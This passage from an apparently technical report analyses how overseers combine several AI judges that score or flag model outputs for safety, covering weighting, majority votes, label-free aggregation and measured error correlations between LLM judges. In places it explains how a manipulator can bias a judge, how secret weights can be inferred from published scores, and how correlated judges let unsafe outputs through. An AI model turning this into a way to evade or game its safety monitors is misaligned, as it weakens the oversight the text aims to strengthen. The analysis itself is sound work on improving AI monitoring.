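These models take the quality of the sources' information as given. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2021) lets two news sources choose how far to slant their reports, in opposite directions, and how noisy to make them. Readers can cancel the slants by following both sources, but in equilibrium the noise is proportional to the slant, so pressure to slant the news also makes it less precise. A reader who needs both sources to remove the slant can't drop the noisier one, so the sources have less reason to compete on quality. Similarly, two judges with opposite slants may cancel each other's bias and still be a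 poor pair if their suppliers know that the overseer needs both.

### Choosing weights against a manipulator

One defence is to rule out negative weights. In the running example, this sets judge 2's weight to zero, so its manipulator has no influence, but the overseer gives up the gain of 0.125. The rule doesn't protect against manipulation of a judge that has a positive weight, and it even helps the manipulator, who no longer has to guess the weight's sign.

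Giving a biased judge less weight can be better than ignoring it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that when people manipulate data more the more it counts, a decision maker should commit in advance to giving the data less weight than will seem best afterwards. With the two judges, suppose larger biases are riskier for the manipulator, who therefore chooses a bias of 8 times judge 2's weight. The overseer doesn't know which way the manipulator wants to push the conclusion, so the overseer can't subtract the bias. If judge 2's weight is w, the bias is 8w and shifts the conclusion by 8w², so the expected mean squared error is V(w) + 64w⁴.

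| How the overseer chooses judge 2's weight | Weight | Size of judge 2's bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores manipulation | −0.25 | 2.00 | 1.125 |
| Adjusts to the bias until the weight settles | −0.147 | 1.18 | 0.926 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | −0.125 | 1.00 | 0.922 |
| Drops judge 2 | 0 | none | 1.00 |

After committing to a weight of −0.125, the overseer will be tempted to switch to −0.167, which would be best if the bias stayed at 1 point. But the manipulator would respond with a larger bias. Most of the improvement in this example comes from allowing for manipulation, and committing to a weight adds little.

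*Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) describes what happens to an overseer who doesn't adjust. In its model, each participant wants the group's conclusion to match their own opinion but incurs a penalty for misreporting. Those with more influence per unit of penalty exaggerate more, which gives them a larger effective weight than intended. For example, if only one of two equally weighted participants can manipulate, and their "manipulability index" is 0.5, their effective weight rises from one half to two thirds.

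Keeping the weights secret doesn't reduce accuracy, and a manipulator who wrongly assumes that judge 2's weight is positive will still set off the reversal. But anyone who sees both judges' scores and the combined score for a single transcript can calculate the weight, as long as the judges' scores differ. On transcript A, where the judges give 5 and 7 and the combined score is 4.5, judge 2's weight is (4.5 − 5)/(7 − 5) = −0.25. People also keep trying to improve their scores when they can't see the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) gives the example of credit scores. The formulas are secret, but people still find plenty of online advice on improving their scores. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) also assumes that people keep trying when the rule is hidden. Krishna and Morgan mention that hiding each expert's existence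 from the other would certainly help in their setting.

An overseer could instead draw the weights at random, so there would be nothing to leak beforehand. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse a worker with two tasks who doesn't know which one the employer will reward more. A worker who dislikes risk divides their effort more evenly, but if that dislike is too weak, some transparent scheme works better. The same limit applies to the manipulator who cares only about the expected shift. To make that shift zero, the overseer would have to draw judge 2's weight from a distribution with mean zero. The expected variance would then be s1² plus D times the variance of the weight, by the formula for V(w), so the overseer would always do worse than with judge 1 alone. In the running example, a weight of −0.25 two thirds of the time and 0.5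 the rest gives an expected variance of 1.25.

Keeping the weights secret has other drawbacks. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision makers can use warnings about gaming to avoid scrutiny of their own choices, and an overseer who publishes safety scores but hides the weights gives people reason to suspect the same. Publishing the weights may also encourage better work. In *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020), a firm that reveals its algorithm can motivate people to improve the features it values.

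The overseer might also choose judges whose manipulators have opposed interests. This works best with positive weights. If judge 1 scores a point too high and judge 2 a point too low, a plain average cancels the two biases. Weights of 1.25 and −0.25 add the biases together instead, so the conclusion is 1.5 points too high and the mean squared error is 3.125, compared with 2.00 for the plain average. If judge 2's manipulator knows the judge's weight is negative, they will flip the judge's bias, so that both judges score a point too high and the conclusion is only 1 point too high. The manipulators are still working against each other, but an overseer who has measured only the biases would think they were working together.

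## Pass or fail verdicts and majority votes

Many AI judges return a verdict instead of a score, either flagging an output as unsafe or passing it as safe. The squared error is 0 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one, so the mean squared error is the share of wrong verdicts. Overseers usually want to split that share into misses, which are unsafe outputs that get no flag, and false alarms, which are safe outputs that get one.

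### Two judges

Suppose two judges each miss 20% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. The overseer can flag an output if either judge flags it, flag it only if both do, or follow judge 1 whenever they disagree. The last rule is the same as using judge 1 alone, because when the judges agree, the overseer is also following judge 1.

If the misses are independent, both judges miss an unsafe output 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If m is the miss rate and the misses have correlation ρ, the figure is

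P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

At ρ = 0.5 this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times the rate for independent judges. If each judge raises a false alarm on 10% of safe outputs, the same formula shows that both do so on 1% of safe outputs when they are independent and on 5.5% at ρ = 0.5. At least one judge raises a false alarm on 20% minus that share, which is 19% when they are independent and 14.5% at ρ = 0.5.

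| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, ρ = 0.5 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either flags | 4% | 12% | 19% | 14.5% |
| Flag if both flag | 36% | 28% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Follow judge 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Correlation brings the results of the other two rules closer to those of judge 1 alone. For "flag if either flags", a correlation of 0.5 halves both the reduction in misses, from 16 percentage points to 8, and the increase in false alarms, from 9 points to 4.5. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe. Compared with judge 1 alone, independent judges catch 16 more unsafe outputs and raise 891 more false alarms, while correlated judges catch 8 more and raise about 446 more. Both pairs raise about 56 more false alarms for each extra unsafe output they catch. An overseer who would accept that ratio should flag an output if either judge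 flags it, and one who wouldn't should flag it only if both do. Correlation makes this choice matter less but doesn't change which rule is better, as long as the correlation is equally strong for misses and false alarms.

That stops being true when the second judge is weaker. In the next example, judge 2 misses 40% of unsafe outputs and raises false alarms on 30% of safe ones, while judge 1 is unchanged. The next table shows how many times as likely each pair of verdicts is on an unsafe output as on a safe one.

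| Verdicts | Independent | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 16 | 5.9 |
| Only judge 1 flags | 4.6 | 176 |
| Only judge 2 flags | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Neither flags | 0.13 | 0.25 |

If the judges' errors are independent, a flag from judge 2 always raises the estimated chance that an output is unsafe, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it always lowers that chance. For example, if 1% of outputs are unsafe, an output that neither judge flagged has a 0.26% chance of being unsafe, while one that only judge 2 flagged has a 0.11% chance. Judge 2's verdict therefore has a negative weight, as its score did. When judge 1 misses an unsafe output, judge 2 also misses it 89% of the time, so a flag from judge 2 alone is nearly always a false alarm. When judge 1 raises a false alarm, judge 2 nearly always does too, so the lack of a flag from judge 2 is evidence that judge 1's flag is correct.

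For this pair, once the correlation passes about 0.36, a flag from judge 2 is evidence that the output is safe, whether or not judge 1 flags it. "Flag if either flags" is then a poor rule. At a correlation of 0.5, it catches about 2 more unsafe outputs per 10,000 than judge 1 alone, with about 900 extra false alarms for each one, compared with about 220 if the judges were independent. However, 0.5 is close to the maximum for this pair. Because the judges have different error rates, they can't make all the same errors, and the highest possible correlation between their false alarms is 0.51.

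### Three judges and Condorcet's theorem

With three judges, the overseer can take a majority vote, which is the rule Condorcet's jury theorem covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem's conditions as each voter having the same probability of being right, above one half, and whether one voter is right being independent of whether the others are. Under these conditions, every increase in the (odd) number of voters makes the majority more accurate. If independent judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three judges, 94.2% with five and 98.0% with nine.

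Now suppose that judge 1 is right 90% of the time and that judges 2 and 3 are right 80% of the time but are identical, perhaps the same model under two product names. Judges 2 and 3 always form the majority, so judge 1's vote never matters and the panel is right 80% of the time. An overseer who believed the three were independent would calculate an accuracy of 92.8% and conclude that the panel was better than judge 1.

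The majority can be less accurate than judge 1 even when the two weaker judges aren't identical. If their errors have correlation ρ and judge 1's errors are independent of theirs, the majority's accuracy is 0.928 − 0.128ρ, which falls below judge 1's 90% once ρ exceeds 0.22. Real panels are often about as accurate as their best judge. On one of Kohli's datasets, nine judges scored 72.0% by majority, and the best of them scored 71.8% alone. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

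Hiding the judges' verdicts from one another isn't enough to make their errors independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, secret voting only stops one vote from influencing another. Voters who share evidence, concepts or distracting circumstances still tend to be right or wrong together, because whatever misleads one of them probably misleads the rest.

One fix is to assume that voters' errors are independent only within groups of items that are alike in every respect that affects several voters at once. But some of these groups consist of misleading items on which each voter is usually wrong, so the other condition tends to fail. Suppose each judge is right 95% of the time on 80% of items, but only 20% of the time on the remaining 20%, which are misleading. Each judge is then right 80% of the time overall. If the judges' errors are independent within each kind of item,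 panels perform as follows.

| Number of judges | Majority right on ordinary items | Majority right on misleading items | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 10.4% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5.8% | 81.1% |
| 9 | almost 100% | 2.0% | 80.4% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Each increase in the panel's size beyond three judges makes it less accurate. This can't happen with a plain average of equally good, equally correlated scores, because its variance never rises as the panel grows. A vote is different because a larger panel's majority is wrong more often on the items its members usually get wrong. The encyclopedia gives a weaker condition that prevents the decline. There must be at least as many items that voters get right 80% of the time as items they get right 20% of the time, and the same must hold for every other such pair of percentages that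 adds up to 100. The invented judges fail this condition because there are no items they get right exactly 80% of the time.

### Learning the error rates without labels

A majority vote gives good and bad judges equal weight. The standard remedy is the model in Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), developed to combine several doctors' records of the same patient when the true answers were unknown. The model gives each observer a separate error rate for each true answer, so an AI judge that gives pass or fail verdicts has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate. It assumes that the observers' errors are independent given the true answer.

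The calculation starts with a guess about whether each item is unsafe, such as the majority verdict, and then repeats two steps until the estimates barely change. It first estimates each judge's error rates as if the current guesses were right, then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each item is to be unsafe.

To recalculate, the overseer starts with the odds that an output is unsafe before any judge reviews it, then multiplies them by one factor per judge. A judge that catches 80% of unsafe outputs and flags 10% of safe ones contributes a factor of 0.8/0.1 = 8 when it flags and 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 when it doesn't. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this method is a weighted vote.

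The result can overrule a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, reading their two categories as unsafe and safe, 20% of items are unsafe. Judges A and B flag an item and judge C does not. A catches 75% of unsafe items but also flags 40% of safe ones, B catches 65% and flags 30%, and C catches 90% and flags 20%. The two products are

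unsafe: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

safe: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

so the item has only an 11% chance of being unsafe, even though two of the three judges flagged it. Two mediocre judges with many false alarms count for less than one good judge, particularly when most items are safe.

The method assumes in both of its steps that the judges' errors are independent, so it fails on the earlier panel of one judge with 90% accuracy and two identical judges with 80%. Suppose that half of the items are unsafe, that each judge errs equally often on safe and unsafe items, and that judge 1's errors are independent of the pair's. Even with the correct error rates, the model gives the pair a combined factor of 4 × 4 = 16 and judge 1 a factor of 9, so its verdict follows the pair whenever they disagree with judge 1. The correct factor for two copies of one judge is 4, so the verdict should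 follow judge 1 instead.

The problem is worse without labels. Independent judges who sometimes err would sometimes disagree, so a model that assumes independence can fit a pair that never disagrees only if both are always right. It would estimate that judges 2 and 3 are 100% accurate and that judge 1, which agrees with them on 74% of items, is 74% accurate. An overseer looking at these estimates would find strong evidence for dropping judge 1, even though it is the best judge.

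Passonneau and Carpenter describe a milder case from their own work, in which annotators marking names in a collection of texts tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. As a result, the annotators agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would produce. Passonneau and Carpenter saw no annotators answering wrongly on purpose in their data, but warn that the model can't separate "the truth from the lies" if too many do.

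### Modelling the dependence between judges

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, replace the independence assumption with a model from the physics of magnets. The paper appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Write J = 1 if a judge flags the output and J = 0 if it doesn't. For each true answer, the probability of a set of verdicts is proportional to

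exp(sum over judges of hⱼJⱼ + sum over pairs of WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

Here hⱼ is judge j's own tendency to flag, and Wⱼₖ is the coupling between judges j and k. A positive coupling makes it more likely that both flag the same output, and a negative coupling makes it less likely.

To decide whether an output is unsafe, the overseer compares the probability of the verdicts if it is unsafe with their probability if it is safe. The logarithm of that ratio is a constant plus

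sum of (hⱼ if unsafe − hⱼ if safe)Jⱼ + sum of (Wⱼₖ if unsafe − Wⱼₖ if safe)JⱼJₖ

This gives a hierarchy of three cases.

- If all couplings are zero, the judges are independent given the truth and the best rule is the weighted vote above.
- If the couplings are the same for safe and unsafe outputs, they cancel. The best rule is still a weighted vote, but its weights and threshold differ from those an overseer would calculate by assuming independence.
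- If the couplings depend on the truth, the pair terms remain. The best rule then has to consider which judges flagged together as well as how many flagged.

The coupling between two judges might be the same for safe and unsafe outputs if they share a prompt or an architecture that makes them respond alike to everything. It might differ if, for instance, unsafe content triggers the same refusal in several judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues illustrate the second case with three judges. Judges 2 and 3 tend to agree on safe outputs and disagree on unsafe ones. If both flag an output and judge 1 doesn't, a majority vote labels it unsafe, but the agreement between judges 2 and 3 can be stronger evidence that the output is safe than their two flags are that it is unsafe.

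Their fully worked example belongs to the middle case. The rule that assumes independence uses every judge's true error rates, yet for one pattern of votes it gives the item a 97% chance of belonging to class 1 when the correct figure is 4%. That pattern occurs on only about one item in 400. Over all eight possible patterns, the independence rule is wrong on 16.2% of items and the best rule on 13.8%. The panel is also unusual because two of its three judges are wrong more often than right.

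#### What happens as the panel grows

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the gap between the two rules needn't close as the overseer adds judges. In their simplest construction, every judge flags half of the safe outputs and half of the unsafe ones, so one judge's verdict alone is useless. The votes split close to evenly on safe outputs, but on unsafe outputs most judges agree, sometimes to flag and sometimes to pass. Under a rule that assumes independence, the votes provide no information, so the rule always gives whichever answer, safe or unsafe, is more common overall, however many judges there are. With a rule based on how lopsided the vote is, the error rate approaches zero as judges are added.

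The second theorem matters more because it covers judges that are each better than chance, and few overseers would use judges that are worthless on their own. The following numbers fit its conditions for a very large panel.

| Kind of output | How often | Share of judges that flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | always | 20% |
| Unsafe | 80% of the time | 90% |
| Unsafe | 20% of the time | 10% |

Each judge catches 74% of unsafe outputs and flags 20% of safe ones. On a fifth of unsafe outputs, though, nearly all the judges fail to flag the output. A rule that assumes independence treats the low share of flags as overwhelming evidence of safety, so it misses all of these outputs. If half of all outputs are unsafe, the rule's error rate is 10%, and adding more judges doesn't reduce it. The best rule flags these outputs because a safe output would be flagged by about 20% of the judges, and these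 are flagged by far fewer.

The theorem shows that adding judges isn't a substitute for modelling how they err together. But its practical use is limited, because distinguishing a 10% share of flags from a 20% share takes at least dozens of judges. With only ten, an overseer would be comparing one flag with two. The rule also works only if the overseer is right about what a shared mistake looks like. If panels raised equally few flags on some safe outputs, the rule's advantage would disappear.

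#### Tests on three datasets

The tests used real panels, and all the models were fitted without labels, by the same kind of repeated estimation as Dawid and Skene's. The three tasks were deciding whether a Wikipedia passage answers a question, identifying toxic comments, and spotting factual errors in summaries of news articles. Balasubramanian and colleagues report these accuracies for a panel of ten judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek.

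| Task | Weighted vote assuming independence | Same couplings for both answers | Couplings that depend on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Most of the gain comes from allowing any coupling at all. Letting the couplings depend on the truth adds about a point on two tasks but loses half a point on the summaries, the smallest dataset, with 1,100 items. One would expect this because ten judges form 45 pairs, so the full model has 90 couplings to estimate and the middle model has 45. An earlier version of the paper, with six judges, reported gains of seven or eight points over the independent weighted vote on all three tasks.

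These are large improvements for a method that needs no labels, but three things make them hard to apply to the overseer's decision. The accuracy tables compare ways of combining judges but omit the best single judge, so the best combination might still be less accurate than one good member. Balasubramanian and colleagues also tuned their methods' settings by hand for best performance, which can favour the more flexible methods. Finally, their theorems describe the best rule when the true couplings are known, but the fitted model estimates them. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest starting with the independence model, checking for correlation between judges that it doesn't explain, and adding couplings only if there is some.

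### When the overseer doesn't know the correlation

An overseer may know how accurate each judge is but not how their errors overlap. The overseer could then choose the rule that has the best worst-case performance across all possible correlations. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) proves that when there are two possible truths and two possible actions, that rule is to use the single best source, here the best judge, and ignore the rest.

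Their example is about whether to treat patients for Covid. Half of the patients have Covid and half have flu, and doctors can observe whether a patient has a cough or a fever. Treating a Covid patient is worth 30, treating a flu patient is worth −20, and no treatment is worth 0. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients. A fever occurs in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. Nobody has studied the two symptoms together.

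Treating everyone with a cough is worth ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient. Treating everyone without a fever is worth ½(0.5 × 30 − 0.1 × 20) = 6.5. Both figures hold whatever the correlation between the symptoms. It seems that a rule using both symptoms ought to beat 8.5, but the symptoms might overlap like this:

| Symptoms | Share of Covid patients | Share of flu patients | Value of treating this group |
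|---|---|---|---|
| Cough, no fever | 50% | 10% | +6.5 |
| Cough and fever | 40% | 40% | +2.0 |
| Fever, no cough | 10% | 50% | −3.5 |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The best policy here is to treat the first two groups and not the third, which means treating everyone with a cough, whether or not they have a fever. This policy has a value of 8.5. No rule gets more under this correlation, so no rule can guarantee more.

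#### Why the proof works

The value of any treatment rule is 15 times the share of Covid patients it treats minus 10 times the share of flu patients it treats. On a graph with these two shares as axes, the rules that use only the cough fill one polygon, and the rules that use only the fever fill another. Choosing at random between a cough rule and a fever rule gives the points on the line between them, so these mixtures fill the smallest convex shape that contains both polygons.

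De Oliveira and colleagues show that, when there are two possible truths, there is always some correlation under which no rule that sees both signals can reach a point outside that shape. The table above is such a case. The value is a linear function of the two shares, so it is highest at a corner, and every corner of the combined shape is a corner of one of the original polygons. Some rule that uses a single source therefore does as well as any rule that uses both.

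The result is easier to see with safety verdicts. The two judges from the earlier example each miss 20% of unsafe outputs and raise false alarms on 10% of safe ones. If the overseer flags whatever either judge flags, the worst case is that the judges miss the same unsafe outputs but raise false alarms on different safe ones. The overseer then has 20% misses and 20% false alarms. If the overseer requires both flags, the worst case is 40% misses and 10% false alarms. Judge 1 alone has 20% misses and 10% false alarms however the two judges' errors overlap.

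For the same reason, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single judge. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of items, exactly two of them could be wrong on 30% of items and all three right on the rest. The majority would then be right only 70% of the time. With a very large panel of such judges, the majority's accuracy could fall to nearly 60%.

#### More than two actions

A second source can improve the guarantee when an overseer has more choices than flag or pass, which is often the case. De Oliveira and colleagues add a flu treatment, worth 30 to a flu patient and −20 to a Covid patient, and let doctors give either treatment, both or neither. Using only one symptom guarantees 8.5 + 6.5 = 15. Using the cough to decide on the Covid treatment and the fever to decide on the flu treatment guarantees 8.5 + 8.5 = 17.

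This works even when the actions aren't separate treatments. Another example has three courses of treatment: a conservative one worth 0 to everyone, an intermediate one worth 30 to Covid patients and −20 to flu patients, and an aggressive one worth 50 and −50. The method splits the choice into steps between neighbouring options and uses the best source for each. Cough is better for deciding whether to move from conservative to intermediate, and fever for deciding whether to go on to aggressive. Patients with a cough and no fever get the aggressive treatment, those with a fever and no cough get the conservative one, and the rest get the intermediate one. This guarantees 12, while using either symptom alone guarantees 10.

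The same kind of problem arises when an overseer can pass an output, send it to a human reader or block it. One judge might be best at deciding what a person should read and another at deciding what to block. With two possible truths, the number of judges needed is at most one less than the number of actions, so this overseer never needs more than two, even if fifty are available. A judge that is good at both decisions but best at neither adds nothing to the guarantee. With more than two possible truths, such as several kinds of danger, an overseer may need more than one judge even to choose between two actions.

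#### Following a judge chosen at random

If all the judges are equally accurate, none of them is the best source. *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) studies this case and finds that, with enough judges, the best rule is to pick one at random and adopt its verdict. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, a randomly chosen one is right 80% of the time however their errors are correlated, while the majority's accuracy can fall to 70%.

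A common complaint about worst-case reasoning is that it judges a rule in situations where no rule could have done well. Arieli and colleagues address this by also considering regret, the gap between a rule's accuracy and that of someone who knew the correlation. For a large panel, the random choice also has the smallest worst-case regret, and no other rule matches it. This may not hold for small panels, and they give an example with two judges in which another rule has lower regret. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) extends the approach to panels in which some members are hostile. The best all-or-nothing rule there is to discard some of the reports and follow a randomly chosen one of the rest.

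#### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The main objection to all of these rules is that the worst correlation may be very unlikely. In the treatment example, a policy of treating anyone who has a cough or lacks a fever would be worth 7.5 under the worst correlation, 8.75 if the symptoms were independent, and 10 under the most favourable correlation. Ignoring the fever avoids a possible loss of 1 but gives up a possible gain of 1.5, which makes sense only for someone who has no idea how the symptoms overlap.

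Overseers usually know something about how their judges' errors are correlated. The worst case for "flag if either flags" requires that two judges never raise the same false alarm, but measured errors of AI judges tend to coincide. Knowing only why they coincide doesn't help. De Oliveira and colleagues show that every pattern of correlation is possible even if shared origins, such as common training data, are the only source of correlation, so the overseer needs to measure the correlation itself.

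The theorem can still apply when the overseer has measured only how some of the judges err together. If the overseer has measured this for judges 1 and 2 but knows nothing about how judge 3 relates to them, the pair can be treated as one source. The overseer works out the best rule for the pair, compares it with judge 3 alone and uses whichever is better. This doesn't work when the measurements overlap, as when the overseer has data on judges 1 and 2 and on judges 2 and 3 but not on judges 1 and 3.

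Even a rough limit on the correlation can justify a second judge. For the two equally accurate judges, suppose labelled examples show that the correlation between misses is at most 0.5 and that the correlation between false alarms isn't negative. Flagging every output that either judge flags then catches at least 8 more of every 100 unsafe outputs than judge 1 alone, and raises at most 9 more false alarms per 100 safe outputs. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, each extra catch comes with at most about 111 extra false alarms. An overseer who would accept that many should use both judges.

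## How far AI judges share their errors

In studies covering several kinds of item, most of the average error correlations between AI models lie between 0.3 and 0.65, which is below the running example's 0.75 but far from independence. By the formula for the effective number of judges, even an unlimited panel at those levels is equivalent to only about one and a half to three independent judges. Whether such a panel is more accurate than its best member is a separate question, and results on it are mixed.

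### Nine judges on language inference

In May 2026, Kohli ran the most detailed test, using nine judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their most common label as the truth. The judges also assessed 1,000 items from RewardBench, picking the better of two answers to a prompt.

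Kohli marked each judge right or wrong on each item, then calculated the correlation between the marks for all 36 pairs of judges.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.2 | 2.35 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Majority vote expected if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Actual majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
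| Dawid and Skene's method | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Inverse-correlation weights | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The majority vote was level with the best judge on MNLI and clearly behind it on the other three.

Choosing judges from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly. On MNLI, the two same-company pairs had correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for the rest. The three most correlated pairs were all between judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature (which makes a model's output more random) barely changed the average correlation across all pairs.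 Asking the judges to reason before answering raised it to 0.46 and lowered the majority vote's accuracy to 69.2%.

Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the panel of nine judges raised the majority's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points (95% interval 0.1 to 2.6). Removing any one of five other judges raised it by 0.5 to 0.9 points, and removing Qwen3-32B or either of the two Llama models lowered it. These changes are small, and the five smaller gains could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those five judges, even though it was the third most accurate on the panel.

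#### What the weighting test shows

The table only partly supports the conclusion Kohli draws from it, that the problem is the correlated judges and not the method of combining them. Any weighting scheme can put all its weight on one judge, and on SNLI this would have raised accuracy from 77.7% to 84.2%. The methods therefore failed to find better weights that existed.

Two of the methods couldn't have found the best weights. The accuracy-based weights were too similar to change much. On MNLI, weighting each judge by its accuracy gives weights from 0.64 to 0.72. The four most accurate judges together weigh 2.78 and the other five weigh 3.30, so the four can never overturn a verdict the five share. The inverse-correlation method resembles the formula for the best weights, but it inverts the correlation matrix instead of the covariance matrix. The correlation matrix contains no information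 about which judges are more accurate, so the method treats all nine as equally precise.

The inverse-correlation weights were still the best combination on three of the four datasets. On AlphaNLI they were 2.5 points worse than a plain vote, even though Kohli estimated them from labelled items and tested them on different items. Clemen and Winkler found the same instability in economic forecasts when the weights depended on many estimated correlations.

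#### Limits of the test

Kohli's judges date from 2024 and 2025, and three of the four tasks concern language inference. The results may differ for long transcripts or code.

Using the most common human label as the truth also turns some disagreements among annotators into judge errors. On 22 of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the "true" label. Disputed labels can't explain all of the shared errors, though, because the effective number of judges was still only 2.7 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

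The "expected if independent" row partly accounts for difficulty by allowing the judges to be less accurate on items that divided the annotators. Kohli found that difficulty measured this way explained only about 7% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. But an item can be easy for people and misleading for models, and the method counts errors on such items as dependence between the judges. Whatever the cause, an overseer can't correct these errors by adding more judges of the same kind.

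### Whether better models share more errors

Kim and colleagues covered more than 350 models but mostly measured something else, which was how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13%. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two, so an overseer could easily have bought both believing they were separate judges.

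Their third test comes closest to the error correlation used here. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs themselves. The error correlation of 0.65 quoted earlier is their regression's estimate for two models of average accuracy from different companies. If each model is one standard deviation more accurate, the estimate is about 0.74. Being from the same company raises the estimated correlation by only 0.02, which could be due to chance.

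Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, using their chance-adjusted measure of similarity. When they had models act as judges, the judges tended to favour models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, scored 38 models on about 8,700 questions each.

A later study suggests that the correlation has risen. Li and colleagues tested 32 models from ten providers, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, on items from the same three inference datasets that Kohli used. The effective number of judges was 1.97 on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. By the formula, these correspond to mean correlations of about 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, all higher than Kohli's. The larger panel includes several versions of some models, which could raise the average, but only 42 of its 496 pairs share a provider. Even if all 42 had a correlation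 of 1, the other pairs would average about 0.44, 0.38 and 0.44. For a different set of 32 judges on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, the effective number was 1.68, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.58.

As models improve, they stop making errors on easy items, and the errors that remain are on items that are hard, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Any good model would make errors on those items, so the greater overlap among better models' errors doesn't prove that they reason more alike. The accuracy of two particular judges also doesn't reliably predict how much their errors overlap. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate of Kohli's judges on MNLI, but its errors overlapped less with the panel's than most other members' errors did.

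An overseer can use this when choosing judges. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them. The best replacements raised the majority vote's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points across the four datasets. On SNLI, the seven-judge panel improved from 85.9% to 88.6%. The models added ranked 11th or lower in individual accuracy, and the models removed ranked 7th or higher. Li and colleagues chose the replacements from thousands of candidate panels using the same items they tested them on, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

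#### When the judge resembles the model under test

Kim and colleagues also used the best model from each provider as a judge, treating its answers as correct. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, and underrated more accurate ones.

Here is an invented example of how this happens. On 100 questions, the judge is right on 80 and the target model on 70. They are both wrong on 15, and on 9 of those they give the same wrong answer. The judge marks the target correct on the 65 questions that both got right, plus those 9, and so reports an accuracy of 74% instead of 70%. The estimate is too high because the judge wrongly credits 9 answers and wrongly rejects only the 5 that the target got right and the judge got wrong.

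When an overseer scores a single target model, this works like a bias. Two judges that both resemble the target will share that bias, so reweighting them won't remove it.

### Correlation is only half of shared error

Two judges can have a low error correlation and still often be wrong together, simply because each is often wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two causes. If the judges wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p1 and p2, then

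P(both accept it) = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

This extends the earlier formula for two pass-or-fail judges to unequal error rates. The second term is the part that comes from the correlation.

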